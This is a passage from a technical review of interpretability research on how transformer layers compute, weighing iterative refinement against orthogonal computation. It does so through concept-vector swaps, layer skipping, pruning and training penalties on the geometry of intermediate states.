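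Related evidence supports the idea that depth is a limit. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, cites work by Yu and colleagues in which multi-step answers improved when lower layers could attend to higher ones.

But the second step can also fail because the bridge entity isn't in a form that the later layers can use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) patched states from the first step to see whether the model could complete the second. The model failed completely on combinations unlike those in training. Adding training examples that map the bridge entity to itself restored two-step reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced a bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the same entity's state from another fact. It tracked the success of these patches during training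 and linked two-step generalization to the gradual alignment of an entity's representations across contexts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found a similar problem when adding new facts to Qwen2.5. When the bridge had the right form at layer 10, where the second step starts reading it, the bridge drifted from that form by layer 24, and accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59. When training instead matched the form at the layer where reading ends, accuracy was 0.62 to 0.71. So representational drift can prevent the model itself from using information, in addition to making it unreadable with a lens.

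The order of the steps is also in dispute. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. In two-step questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. But in four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward blocks recall many related facts at once and that later attention blocks select among them.

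Their finding is evidence against strictly sequential steps, but it isn't good evidence for refinement. An answer that Patchscopes can decode at layer 4 may be a guess from part of the question, and the model may still need the intermediate steps to choose it over other candidates. We can find out whether it does by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes, but not by decoding alone.

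### Swapping two lens coordinates

Back-patching replaces a whole state, so it doesn't show which part of the state mattered. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two concepts in a state and leave the rest of it unchanged. The procedure at one layer and position has four steps.

1. Take the J-lens vectors of the source concept and the target concept, v_s and v_t, and make them the two columns of a matrix V.
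2. Compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. These are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to the state h.
3. Exchange the two numbers in c to get c′.
4. Replace the state with h′ = h + V(c′ − c), and run the remaining layers.

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The state h contains 3 units of v_s, 1 unit of v_t and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 1 unit of v_s and 3 units of v_t, so h′ = (2.8, 2.4, 5). Finding the original amounts, 3 and 1, requires the pseudoinverse because v_s and v_t are not orthogonal. Their dot products with h are 3.6 and 2.8, which count the shared part twice.

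The swap leaves everything orthogonal to both lens vectors unchanged. If the lens vectors have equal length, it also preserves the length of the state, so normalization doesn't rescale the remainder. But if the output direction overlaps with the lens vectors, the swap also changes the answer's score directly. A tester can measure this direct change by taking the dot product of h′ − h with the difference between the new and old answers' unembedding rows, after folding in the normalization gains.

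### Naming a concept

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model had chosen soccer, swapping the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". They repeated this with other items that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

They then tested whether the J-lens vectors had captured the important part of a concept. For each concept, they recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They split this vector into a J-space part, made from its 16 best-fitting J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

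| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's small effect fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values throughout the network, so that effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

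The researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6.5 percent of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling strengthened the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder. The 59 percent therefore shows that the J-space part has a much larger effect for its size, but not that it causes most of the effect at its natural strength. In a related test, where the model had to report a concept the researchers had injected, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

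These results also do little to distinguish the two accounts, because the concept being swapped is the answer itself. The J-lens chooses directions that make the model more likely to output a word, so swapping them should change which word it outputs. Testing for computation in other directions requires swapping a concept that the model uses but doesn't output.

### Swapping an intermediate step

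When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction at every position in the spider question, the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the question or the answer. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the answer expected after the swap the most likely one in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

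Swapping the vector for "spider" might change the answer only because that vector contains some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. If the intermediate swap had worked only by carrying part of the answer, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

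The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. They averaged the states from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of these vectors usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of their variance. Swapping only this part produced the predicted answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 60 percent for the pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked on 28 percent, but most of that effect also passed through the J-space, since the rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

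Arithmetic is an even clearer test because each step has a different numerical effect. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the intermediate values are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. In Opus 4.5, the researchers replaced each value by adding the difference between two average states, without using the J-lens. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, replacing 42 at around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers.

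In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, as expected from 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made the most likely answer 133, or 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so 63 couldn't have been acting as a fixed push toward one answer. Similarly, when Model O is patched with a donor that has the same answer, the result depends on what the later layers do with the new fact.

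A model that only strengthens its answer along the output direction wouldn't respond to the swaps this way. The swaps are therefore strong evidence that the model computes with content other than its eventual answer, as the orthogonal-computation account requires. They contradict the strong version of refinement. The weak version could still be true, because the same state could also contain a developing answer.

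The J-lens finds this content along directions tied to other words, such as "spider", and by the later middle layers these directions partly match those words' unembedding rows. So the swaps also don't show that the content is hidden from the unembedding. The earlier effect of the intermediate swap doesn't prove that its direction is exactly orthogonal to the answer's. The dot product described above would measure how much of the new answer the swap adds directly.

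The J-lens may miss other parts of the computation. In the arithmetic problem, swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, although the model needs both numbers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. In a test with 16 kinds of question, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another. The predicted answer became the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of 48 for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept had only a weak J-lens signal. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked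 to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it must have kept the information it needed for that task in some other form.

### A mixed replication

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators repeated some of these experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked Nanda to write, reports that the tests on multilingual prompts succeeded but the arithmetic and poetry tests failed. Nanda suggests that experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

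The two-step factual questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda's explanation is that some of these questions may not need two steps. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly a general "Frenchness" direction plus a "capital city" direction. A model could find both at the same time and add them. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer without a second lookup.

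This explanation could also account for some of the country swaps in Claude, where the same change from France to China gave the right new capital, language and continent. It doesn't fit Claude's two-step results as well, where the intermediate swap took effect before the answer swap. It fits the arithmetic results even less, since replacing 21 or 42 with the same number gave different answers. Anyone testing a new model should therefore swap both the intermediate concept and the answer, layer by layer, and include questions where the same replacement should lead to different answers at different steps.

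## Skipping and reordering whole layers

Unlike replacing a direction, skipping a whole layer doesn't require the researcher to know or guess which direction holds the content. The researcher leaves out layer 40, for example, runs the rest of the model and looks at what changes. These experiments provide the strongest recent evidence for refinement, at least in the second half of the network, though skipping a layer removes its whole update, whatever direction that update had.

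### How the tests work

Researchers skip layer s by setting h_s = h_(s−1), so layer s adds nothing to the state that the next layer receives. They swap two adjacent layers by running layer s + 1 before layer s. Neither change alters the weights.

The simplest outcome to measure is the prediction, for example the share of positions where the top token stays the same. Csordás and colleagues also measure what happens to the later layers. They run the same text with and without layer s and compare each later layer's update u_l with its new value u′_l:

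effect of layer s on layer l = |u_l − u′_l| / |u_l|

The value is 0 if layer l's update is unchanged, and 1 if the change is as long as the update itself.

A variant of this test skips the layer only up to some position in the text and measures the effect only after that position. A layer's update at one token can affect the prediction made at that token, or it can add information that later tokens retrieve through attention. If the layer only adjusts the prediction at the current token, skipping it at earlier positions does not change the computation at later ones.

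The table shows what the tests give on the three toy models, which all score 4 when intact.

| Test | Model R (refines) | Model D (drifts) | Model O (orthogonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score with layer 1, 2, 3 or 4 skipped | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| Largest effect on a later update, skipping layer 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.63, 0.78, 0.85 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Final score with layers 1–2, 2–3 or 3–4 swapped | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

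Model O tolerates every swap, as Model R does, because it can store the two facts in either order. Swapping layers therefore identifies only the drifting model. The effect on later updates is more informative because it also distinguishes Model O, whose last layer depends on two earlier ones, from Model R, whose layers don't use each other's outputs.

### A change around the midpoint

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated the main tests on other sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Qwen 3, and the conference version of the paper adds OLMo 2.

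They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the state it is added to. The ratio held steady through the first half of Llama 70B, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the state grows with depth and weight decay discourages the larger weights that later layers would need to keep the ratio constant. But the state grows gradually. If all updates were equally long and mutually orthogonal, the ratio would fall by only about 2.5 percent between layers 39 and 41.

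Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, and skipping it only at earlier positions had little effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens output began to converge on the final prediction. Layers also switched from erasing the incoming state to strengthening it, as measured by the cosine with that state. Yet skipping a late layer changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the current token's probabilities and computes few results that are reused elsewhere.

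I think the combination of the last two facts is better evidence than either alone. (To spell it out, skipping layer s changes the final state by

−u_s + the sum over later layers of (u′_l − u_l)

and if the sum is negligible, only the missing update itself is left to change the prediction.) The unembedding must then read that update directly, so the update must have a component along some tokens' rows, apart from any effect through the final normalization. That is close to what refinement says.

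But the sum, though small, is not zero, and a late layer of Llama 70B can have dozens of layers after it. If 30 later updates each changed by 10 percent of their length in a shared direction, the indirect effect would be three times as large as a single update. The inference also gives little information about how much of the update lies along those unembedding rows, since a small component along them can change a logit a lot. The cosine between the update and the incoming state doesn't measure this either, and Csordás and colleagues warn that it misses new features written alongside old ones.

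They report the largest effect over all positions and prompts, because a deep computation might need some layers only rarely. Using the maximum makes the small values for late layers more convincing, at least for the ten problems tested. The results for later positions could have a more mundane explanation, though, because later tokens have only ten layers left to read and use what layer 70 writes at an earlier token.

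The pattern is common but not universal. It is weaker in Qwen 3, and in the 32B version the layers before about layer 40 seem to work independently of what earlier positions computed, until a single layer around there brings in most of the information from those positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found the contrast between early and late layers in protein models. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their depth more effectively if training starts with a shallow network and gradually inserts layers in the middle. So the weakness of the second half comes at least partly from how people usually train these models.

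It's also unclear whether everything changes at one depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and estimated the depth of each transition.

| Sign of the transition | Where it occurs, as a share of depth |
|---|---|
| Cosine to the incoming state turns positive | 43 to 75% |
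| Logit lens divergence falls below half its maximum | 75 to 95% |
| Lens and final output share over 30% of their top five tokens | 86 to 97% |

The middle row leaves out one result of 7 percent. Hu and colleagues say the lens measures are somewhat unstable. In the 32B base model on GSM8K, the cosine turned positive at layer 46 and the divergence halved at layer 57. For about eleven layers, the model was strengthening something while the logit lens's prediction still differed strongly from the final output. It may have been strengthening an answer in drifted directions, or features that aren't the answer at all.

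### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem in steps has to run the later steps in later layers, unless it writes the intermediate results out as text. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

depth score = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

A layer's importance here is the effect of skipping it on later positions. The score is the average layer number weighted by importance, so a four-layer model with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1 scores 2, and one with the reverse order scores 3. The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. These tests used 20 problems at each difficulty level and 20 questions for each number of steps.

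They also replaced one token's state after a given layer with an uninformative average state, to see how many layers into the model the prediction still depended on that token. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layers, then stopped mattering at the same point. They argue that if the model worked step by step, the numbers used in later steps should matter until later layers. The results for the two-step factual question were less clear.

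Neither test rules out steps carried out at the position that produces the answer. The depth score would miss these steps because it counts only effects on later positions. The replacement test shows when attention stops fetching the inputs, which may be well before the model combines them. Model O, for example, has fetched both of its facts by layer 2. Replacing their source tokens after that has no effect, although the multiplication doesn't happen until layer 4.

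Gurnee and colleagues also found direct evidence of ordered steps in a different model, Claude. When they replaced intermediate values in its arithmetic, the later values took effect at later layers. On the family stories used by Curth and colleagues, pretrained models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relations got longer, and some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers when the task was easier. This evidence was limited, but it became clearer after fine-tuning on the task. Csordás and colleagues found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same task made little difference.

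Hu and colleagues found that models did not consistently use more layers as tasks got harder, from common-sense questions to GSM8K to competition maths. They also found no such increase in versions of Qwen trained to write long chains of reasoning, which suggests that those models gain from producing more text rather than from using more layers per token.

The main counter-evidence comes from *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026), which applied the skipping test to models that plan, call tools and read the results over several turns. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking hardly affected later predictions. By the fourth turn, skipping layers 10 to 45 had a pronounced effect. The same shift appeared on two separate sets of tasks and in a second model.

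Before accepting this, I'd want to see the effects measured over the same number of positions in every turn. Cui and Luo also take the largest effect over positions when they compare layers, and each turn adds text, so the largest effect could grow even if the model's use of its layers doesn't change. For example, if a large effect occurs by chance at one position in 10,000, a turn with 1,000 positions will contain at least one about 10 percent of the time, and a turn with 20,000 positions about 86 percent of the time.

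### The same computation, spread thinner

Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. To find out whether the extra layers do anything new, they compared the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer 14B version. For every pairing of a layer in the small model with a layer in the large one, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's state on the same text. This took more than 1,300 maps.

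The layers of the two models matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match in the small one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

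This result comes from only one pair of models, and the best match may not be close. It also doesn't favour refinement over orthogonal computation. A linear map can rotate any direction into any other, so the comparison doesn't depend on where the output direction is. Comparing two versions of Model O, one with its work spread over twice as many layers, would also produce a diagonal.

### Four proposed stages

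Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models and tested the models on a million tokens of varied text. The models were robust to these changes except in the first and last layers, and overall they kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

The first layer was the exception in every model. Without it, the predictions became almost uniformly uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, which the rest of the network needs to identify the current token. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, but not in GPT-2.

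They combined these results with other measurements, including some on Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins nearby tokens into words and names | attention concentrates on the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds features that depend on context | probes for word meaning do best, while the logit lens remains uncertain |
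| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | removes unlikely candidates | neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber them |

In this scheme, orthogonal computation describes the first half of the network fairly well, and refinement describes the second half. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. Lombardo and colleagues, for instance, place the turn toward the unembedding in only about the last fifth of the layers.

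Of this evidence, only the neuron counts measure direction. As in Geva and colleagues' work, each feed-forward neuron's fixed vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if its vector gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, and a suppression neuron if it gives a few tokens much lower scores. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 percent of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them near the end.

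Late feed-forward blocks therefore contain many neurons that write along the rows of particular tokens. The counts don't measure how often those neurons are active, or whether the tokens they promote include the answer. Most neurons also remain unexplained. Even in the Phi models with the highest counts, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25 percent were suppression neurons, which leaves about 60 percent in neither group.

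Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half made the final prediction more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen it. But repeating the last layer of Model O also doubles its score, so the added confidence could come from either sharpening or a late write.

When neighbouring layers were swapped in the first half of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward block produced an update closer to its neighbour's usual one than to its own. After the midpoint, swapped blocks still produced their usual updates, which were nearly orthogonal to their neighbours'. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a change from iterative refinement to specialized computation, which sounds like the opposite of what Csordás and colleagues found at the same depth.

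The two results are compatible. Csordás and colleagues compare a layer's update with the incoming state, Lad and colleagues compare it with a neighbouring layer's update, and neither group compares it with the output direction. Two updates can be nearly orthogonal to each other and still both raise the answer's score. For example, if each has a cosine of 0.3 with the answer's direction and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.09.

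*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* tested order in another way, by giving consecutive pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B the same input and running them in parallel. Average benchmark accuracy fell by only 1.5 percent, even though neither layer in a pair received the other's output. Many adjacent layers evidently don't depend much on each other.

### How many layers a model can lose

A model that loses one layer still has dozens of others that can compensate. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed blocks of consecutive layers. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, and after deleting it they repaired the model with a small amount of further training, which they call healing.

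Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and about 20 percent in Qwen. The easiest layers to remove were usually deep ones, though not the very last.

Even after healing, though, the next-token loss rose steadily with every layer removed. In Llama 2 70B, scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store most of the knowledge and deeper ones matter for reasoning.

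*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) shows how much such conclusions depend on the test. Song, Wang and colleagues deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to generate its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also substantially lowered the score.

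The effect of deleting layers also depended on the task. Looking up a value in a list of pairs depended almost entirely on the first few layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the older Llama 1 7B, it also depended on some middle layers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B was sensitive to the deletion of individual layers throughout the network, such as 6, 23 and 35, and the worst deletions lowered its score by more than 50 points. Layer 35 is the model's last, so its importance isn't evidence of deep reasoning.

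Generation tasks may exaggerate the importance of late layers, because small errors accumulate. If a deletion changes one token in a hundred, a 200-token solution has a 13 percent chance of staying unchanged. Gromov and colleagues tested this idea by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its performance remained robust. But the intact model scored about 43 percent with the written reasoning and 69 percent without it, so the answers may not have depended much on the reasoning.

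The two studies' HellaSwag results conflict. Song and colleagues found that deleting middle or late layers from Llama 3.1 8B barely changed performance, while Gromov and colleagues found that performance dropped immediately in Llama 2 70B. The studies used different models, and Gromov and colleagues removed blocks and retrained, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

### Small updates can point anywhere

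If deleting a layer barely hurts a model's performance, that shows only that the layer's update was small or redundant, or that later layers could compensate for its loss. It doesn't show that the layer was refining an answer that was already there.

High similarity between states doesn't prove that layers repeat or strengthen earlier updates. In an idealized network described by Gahtan and colleagues, no layer does either, because all updates are equally long and mutually orthogonal. Yet layer 5 turns the state by about 27 degrees and layer 41 by only 9. A method that removes the layers with the smallest turn, such as Gromov and colleagues', would therefore choose deep layers. Gahtan and colleagues also define effective depth, which estimates how many distinct states a model passes through. It is 1.98 for 80 such updates, so a very low value doesn't mean that a model has unnecessary layers.

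Small orthogonal updates can also produce the same deletion results as refinement. Suppose that in Model R, ten layers each add 0.4 to the answer's score, for a total of 4. In Model O, ten layers each store a tenth of the fact a, and the last layer multiplies the total by b as before. Deleting any one of the ten layers lowers the final score to 3.6 in both models, and swapping any two of them changes nothing. In Model O, the deletion also changes the last layer's update by 10 percent, which would look like a weak effect on a heatmap of real layers.

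The tester can separate them by splitting the skipped layer's update into its component along the output direction and the remainder, then deleting one part at a time. As in the test for self-repair, the tester has to repeat each deletion with the later updates held fixed.

| Deleted from one of the ten layers | Spread-out R, normal run | Spread-out R, later updates held | Spread-out O, normal run | Spread-out O, later updates held |
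|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Part along the output direction | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Remainder | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |

In a real model, the remainder will usually be far longer than the other part, so the test also needs a control that deletes an equally long piece in a random direction. Even with that control, the damage from deleting the remainder could come from a drifting answer. One can check for this by patching in activations from another prompt with the same answer.

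Applying the test to the second half of Llama 3.1 70B could show that Csordás and colleagues' conclusion is wrong. If those layers refine the answer, deleting the small part of each update that lies along the output direction should cause most of the damage that skipping the whole layer causes, and holding the later updates fixed should barely change the result.

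## Training models to stay on or off the output direction

Ablation, patching and layer skipping test a model that has already been trained. They can show what that model depends on, but not whether a differently organized model would have worked as well. Ordinary training may keep the answer off the output direction until the late layers because writing it earlier would hurt the predictions, or only because the loss doesn't reward an early answer. To find out which, researchers can train new models with a penalty that favours one geometry and compare their predictions with those of ordinary models.

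If a model trained to keep its answer on the output direction from the first layers predicts text as well as an ordinary model, then models don't need to stay off that direction. If it predicts worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the geometry or the training penalty, which competes with the main loss and can make training unstable.

### Rewarding early answers

Early-exit training pushes models toward early answers to save time. If layer 16 of 32 already predicts an easy token, the model can skip the rest. *LayerSkip* (2024) describes a version whose loss is a weighted sum over layers:

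loss = e_1 · CE(h_1) + e_2 · CE(h_2) + … + e_L · CE(h_L)

CE(h_l) is the usual next-token loss, computed by decoding layer l with the model's final readout. The weights e_l add up to 1 and grow with depth. In effect, this trains the model to do well under the logit lens.

After further training of Llama 2 7B with this loss and random layer skipping, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.1 at layer 16 and stayed at 4.3 at the last layer. But the last layer's score on the MMLU exam fell from 46.0 to 43.1 percent. Applying the loss to every layer at every step harmed the last layer more, so the recipe trains only some of the exits at a time. In the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), the weights of the early exits similarly shrink during training so that the exits don't conflict with the main objective.

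Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, trained 24-layer models with 340 million to 2 billion parameters from scratch, splitting each into two or four modules and training every module to predict the next token. Perplexity was 3 to 4 percent higher than with ordinary training for two modules and 6 to 11 percent higher for four, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed within one point of the ordinary models.

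Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar increase in loss in smaller models. With four blocks, the loss rose by 0.062 to 0.132 nats, which raises perplexity by 6 to 14 percent. Later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions.

These figures overstate the harm done by requiring early answers, because both studies also block gradients between modules. An early module therefore isn't trained to prepare information that a later one needs, the way the first layers of Model O do. Neither study requires the state itself to lie along the output direction, because a small trained network sits between each module and its readout. In Yin and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, the early exits agreed with the final prediction 71 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 51 percent for the middle layers of an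 ordinary model. But each exit had two extra transformer blocks that the ordinary layers lacked.

It may be possible to make early layers readable without hurting performance. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that randomly skipping layers during pretraining lowers the loss at every exit, without adding a training penalty at the exits. Models trained with a decreasing skip rate also reached the lowest final loss for a given amount of compute. Skipping layers reduces the compute per training step, so some of this gain may come from training on more text.

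### Ordinary training moves the other way

Without training designed to prevent it, models' intermediate layers become harder to decode into the output as pretraining proceeds. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that the intermediate layers of Pythia grow less similar to the final output during pretraining. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured how much more the last layer changes the direction of the hidden state than the layer before it does. In Pythia 12B, this difference grew ninefold between the first fifth of training and the end.

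Shibata and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on such turns, weighted toward the last layers. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model, the last layer's turn shrank from about 32 degrees to 5, and the average score on nine tasks rose from 60.2 to 60.8. They found similar small gains at 170 million and 1 billion parameters, so these models don't need a large turn in the last layer.

The penalty compares each state with the previous one, not with the output direction, so this isn't direct evidence that a model can reach its answer early. Early prediction doesn't require consecutive states to be similar. In a Llama model trained with the *LayerSkip* recipe, the middle layers had learned to predict the next token, but the last layer still turned the state sharply.

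### Pulling every layer toward the output

Oskin penalized the geometry itself, using the same small 12-layer architecture whose ordinary versions write the answer late. The first penalty compares what the logit lens shows at each layer with the final prediction:

penalty = (α/L) · sum over layers of KL(final distribution, layer l's distribution)

Oskin raised the coefficient α, which sets the penalty's strength, from 0.1 to 10. The angle between the middle layers' decoded logits and the final logits was 75 degrees without the penalty and fell to 45, 24, 18 and then 15 degrees as α increased. The model's quality fell at every step. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, dropped from 0.271 to 0.142, and its perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

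This penalty requires more of early layers than the refinement account claims they do. Suppose the scores in Model R, the toy model that refines, are the log-odds of the right answer. The model then gives that answer a probability of 73 percent after layer 1 and 98 percent after layer 4. The penalty increases with this difference, even though the state has pointed exactly along the output direction from the start. The loss of quality is therefore stronger evidence against forcing early layers to finish the prediction than against letting them point toward it.

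Oskin's second penalty is closer to the refinement account because it depends only on direction. It centres each layer's decoded logits and the final logits, takes the cosine between them, and penalizes the squared difference between that cosine and 1. With this penalty, the states came within about 13 degrees of the output. Of fifteen runs, eight reached the end of training and six gave usable models, which averaged 0.258 on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5. Both figures are within the range of the usable ordinary models.

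In these models, direct logit attribution shows that feed-forward blocks contributed +9103 to the answer's score and attention contributed −8113. The remaining 990 is only about 6 percent of their total contributions for and against the answer. In ordinary models, the feed-forward total was 255 and attention contributed almost nothing. The models with large opposing contributions would still look like nearly perfect refinement under the logit lens, so an early, stable lens trace doesn't show that the layers are making small improvements to a guess.

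According to Oskin, attention writes against the answer to cancel the blur that averaging would cause. The penalty may also encourage this cancellation. It depends only on the state's direction after both blocks of a layer have written, so huge writes in opposite directions go unpenalized as long as their sum points the right way. Adding a penalty on the length of each write would show whether a model can keep its answer on the output direction without these huge opposing writes.

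In Oskin's paper, the six usable models trained with the angle penalty match ordinarily trained models on perplexity, LAMBADA and BLiMP, a test of grammar. The first penalty made models worse at every strength. At the same coefficient, it gave 0.191 on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 22.0. The abstract reports matching benchmarks for pressing every layer onto the output direction, and describes this as the pressure that early-exit training applies. But early-exit training rewards accurate predictions at each layer, which is closer to the first penalty, so the matching benchmarks don't show that early-exit training doesn't hurt performance.

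### A cost that benchmarks may miss

Oskin reports one drawback of the angle penalty. In layers 0 to 6, the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the states use, fell from about 24 to 14. The drop did not show up in any of the three benchmarks.

It's unclear whether the models lost anything useful. The ratio may have fallen only because these models' writes along the output directions are much larger. Recomputing it without those directions would show whether the rest of the space had shrunk. The ratio also depends on how it is measured. A follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), gives early-layer ratios of 98 to 107 for what appear to be the same five ordinary models, whose perplexities match.

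The models may also have kept computing in orthogonal directions. When a layer's decoded logits are 13 degrees from the final logits, about 5 percent of their squared length is orthogonal to the final logits. The orthogonal share in the residual stream could be larger, because content in directions that the unembedding weights weakly has little effect on the penalty. So these runs show that training can force models to refine the output direction from the early layers, but not that this refinement replaced computation in orthogonal directions.

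### Demanding orthogonality

Oskin next reversed the angle penalty's target for the first half of the network, training layers 0 to 5 to stay at 90 degrees to the final logits and layers 6 to 11 to point along them. Six of eight runs diverged. The two that finished met the angle targets equally well, but one had a perplexity of 20.6 and the other 33.0. In the worse run, the states in the first few layers grew to 114 times their ordinary length and collapsed to about two effective dimensions.

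Oskin counts both as successes, although ordinary runs with perplexities of 21.6 or higher counted as failures. By that standard, at most one of the eight succeeded.

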